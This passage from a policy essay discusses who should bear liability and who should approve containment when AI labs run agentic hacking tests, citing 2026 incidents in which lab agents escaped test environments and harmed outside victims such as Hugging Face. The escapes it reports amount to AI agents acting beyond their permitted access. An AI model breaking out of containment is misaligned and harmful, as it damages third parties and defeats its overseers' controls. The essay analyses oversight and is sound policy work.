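A victim could sue a lab for negligence, or failing to take reasonable care. OpenAI's alert of 27 June would help the victim show that the company had reason to expect trouble. But American courts often limit negligence claims for purely financial losses, and much of what Hugging Face lost was staff time and the cost of securing its systems. Laws against computer intrusion also let some victims sue, but they generally require intentional access. A victim would have the same trouble proving intent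 as a prosecutor.

California's suit wouldn't necessarily fill that gap. The state is asking the court to restore money or property that OpenAI acquired through unfair practices, but OpenAI never received the money Hugging Face spent on cleanup.

Lawmakers could instead make labs strictly liable for escapes, so that a victim would have to prove only that the lab's agent caused the harm. Courts already treat some unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting, this way. The lab could choose its own containment and pay for the damage if it failed, which would reduce the need for an outsider to judge the environment beforehand. This would work well for losses the lab can afford, provided the victim can trace the attack. It would not work well for the largest disasters, where prior approval matters most.

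When a testing firm runs the environment, its contract with the lab can set which of them bears the cost of an incident, though it can't normally take away an outsider's right to sue. Irregular found that the incidents its customers disclosed came from one fault in one test scenario. A column in SC Media argues that contracts with testing firms are too narrow to handle a shared fault like this, because most require notice only when something goes wrong in the customer's own test.

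The column proposes that testers record the software version, network policy, permitted targets and safeguards for every run. If a tester later finds a serious fault, it would have to tell every customer whose runs used the affected setup, and identify those runs on request. Good records could have helped Irregular's customers find their cases much sooner. But they wouldn't directly help an outside victim, so the contract should also specify who warns the victim and how soon.

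Anthropic has resumed outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and placed new requirements on the firms that run the tests, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents*. Anthropic therefore supervises its own outside testers. This is probably sensible, because Anthropic controls access to the models, but it makes the testers a less independent check on the company.

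### Objections to outside approval

There may not be enough qualified people. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared its evaluators to bank examiners, but Krell pointed out that large banks get teams of resident examiners with decades of established practice. The outside investigation of the July breach had the same problem. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, wrote that the AI agents they used to analyse the records often gave answers that were wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

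The number of reviewers needed is a good reason not to require outside approval for everything. If a lab started 200 agentic research jobs a week and each review took four hours, outside approval would take 800 hours a week, or 20 full-time reviewers for one lab. If the lab needed approval only for the first safeguards-off hacking test of a stronger model and for restarts after a containment failure, there might be five cases a week. At 20 hours each, two or three reviewers could handle them. These numbers are invented, but the narrower rule would clearly need far fewer experts.

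Delay is a smaller problem under a narrow rule. OpenAI's autumn stoppage lasted 11 days, so a three-day outside review at the end would have extended it to 14. Evaluators already working inside the company could have reviewed the repairs as engineers made them, which might have added almost no time. An approver could still become too cautious, because people would blame it for an escape but probably wouldn't notice the harm from a needless refusal. A deadline, written reasons and a right of appeal would reduce that danger.

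Labs also fear that an evaluator's staff could take valuable information to a competitor, and both OpenAI and Anthropic sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. This year, attackers stole a METR key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems, though METR believes they didn't reach anything sensitive. METR (2026) says that outside experts advise it on security and that it conducts security tests and audits at least once a year.

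Keeping the evidence inside the lab is a better protection. During the pilot at OpenAI, the two reviewers used company devices that never left the building, and staff accompanied them on site. Reviewers who only have to approve a sandbox need network plans, logs, test results and the ability to try the connections themselves, but not the model's architecture or a copy of its parameters. Some of that information would help an attacker, so involving reviewers adds risk, but much less than sending an unreleased model to another company.

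The last objection is that outside bodies have also failed at containment, as Irregular and AISI both did in 2026. Those failures are a reason to doubt a rule that relies on asking an expert. But in both cases the organisation that ran the test also judged whether its environment was safe, just as the labs do. A second organisation that tried to reach the internet from Irregular's machines would have found the open connection, even if its own tests were no better run.

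That suggests separating the job of running a test site from the job of approving it. A government institute could approve a private firm's site, and someone else would have to approve the institute's own. The approver's main advantage would be that it had no deadline to meet and hadn't built the site. The approver could still be wrong, so the lab should remain fully responsible for an approved test, and anyone on the lab's staff should still be able to stop it.
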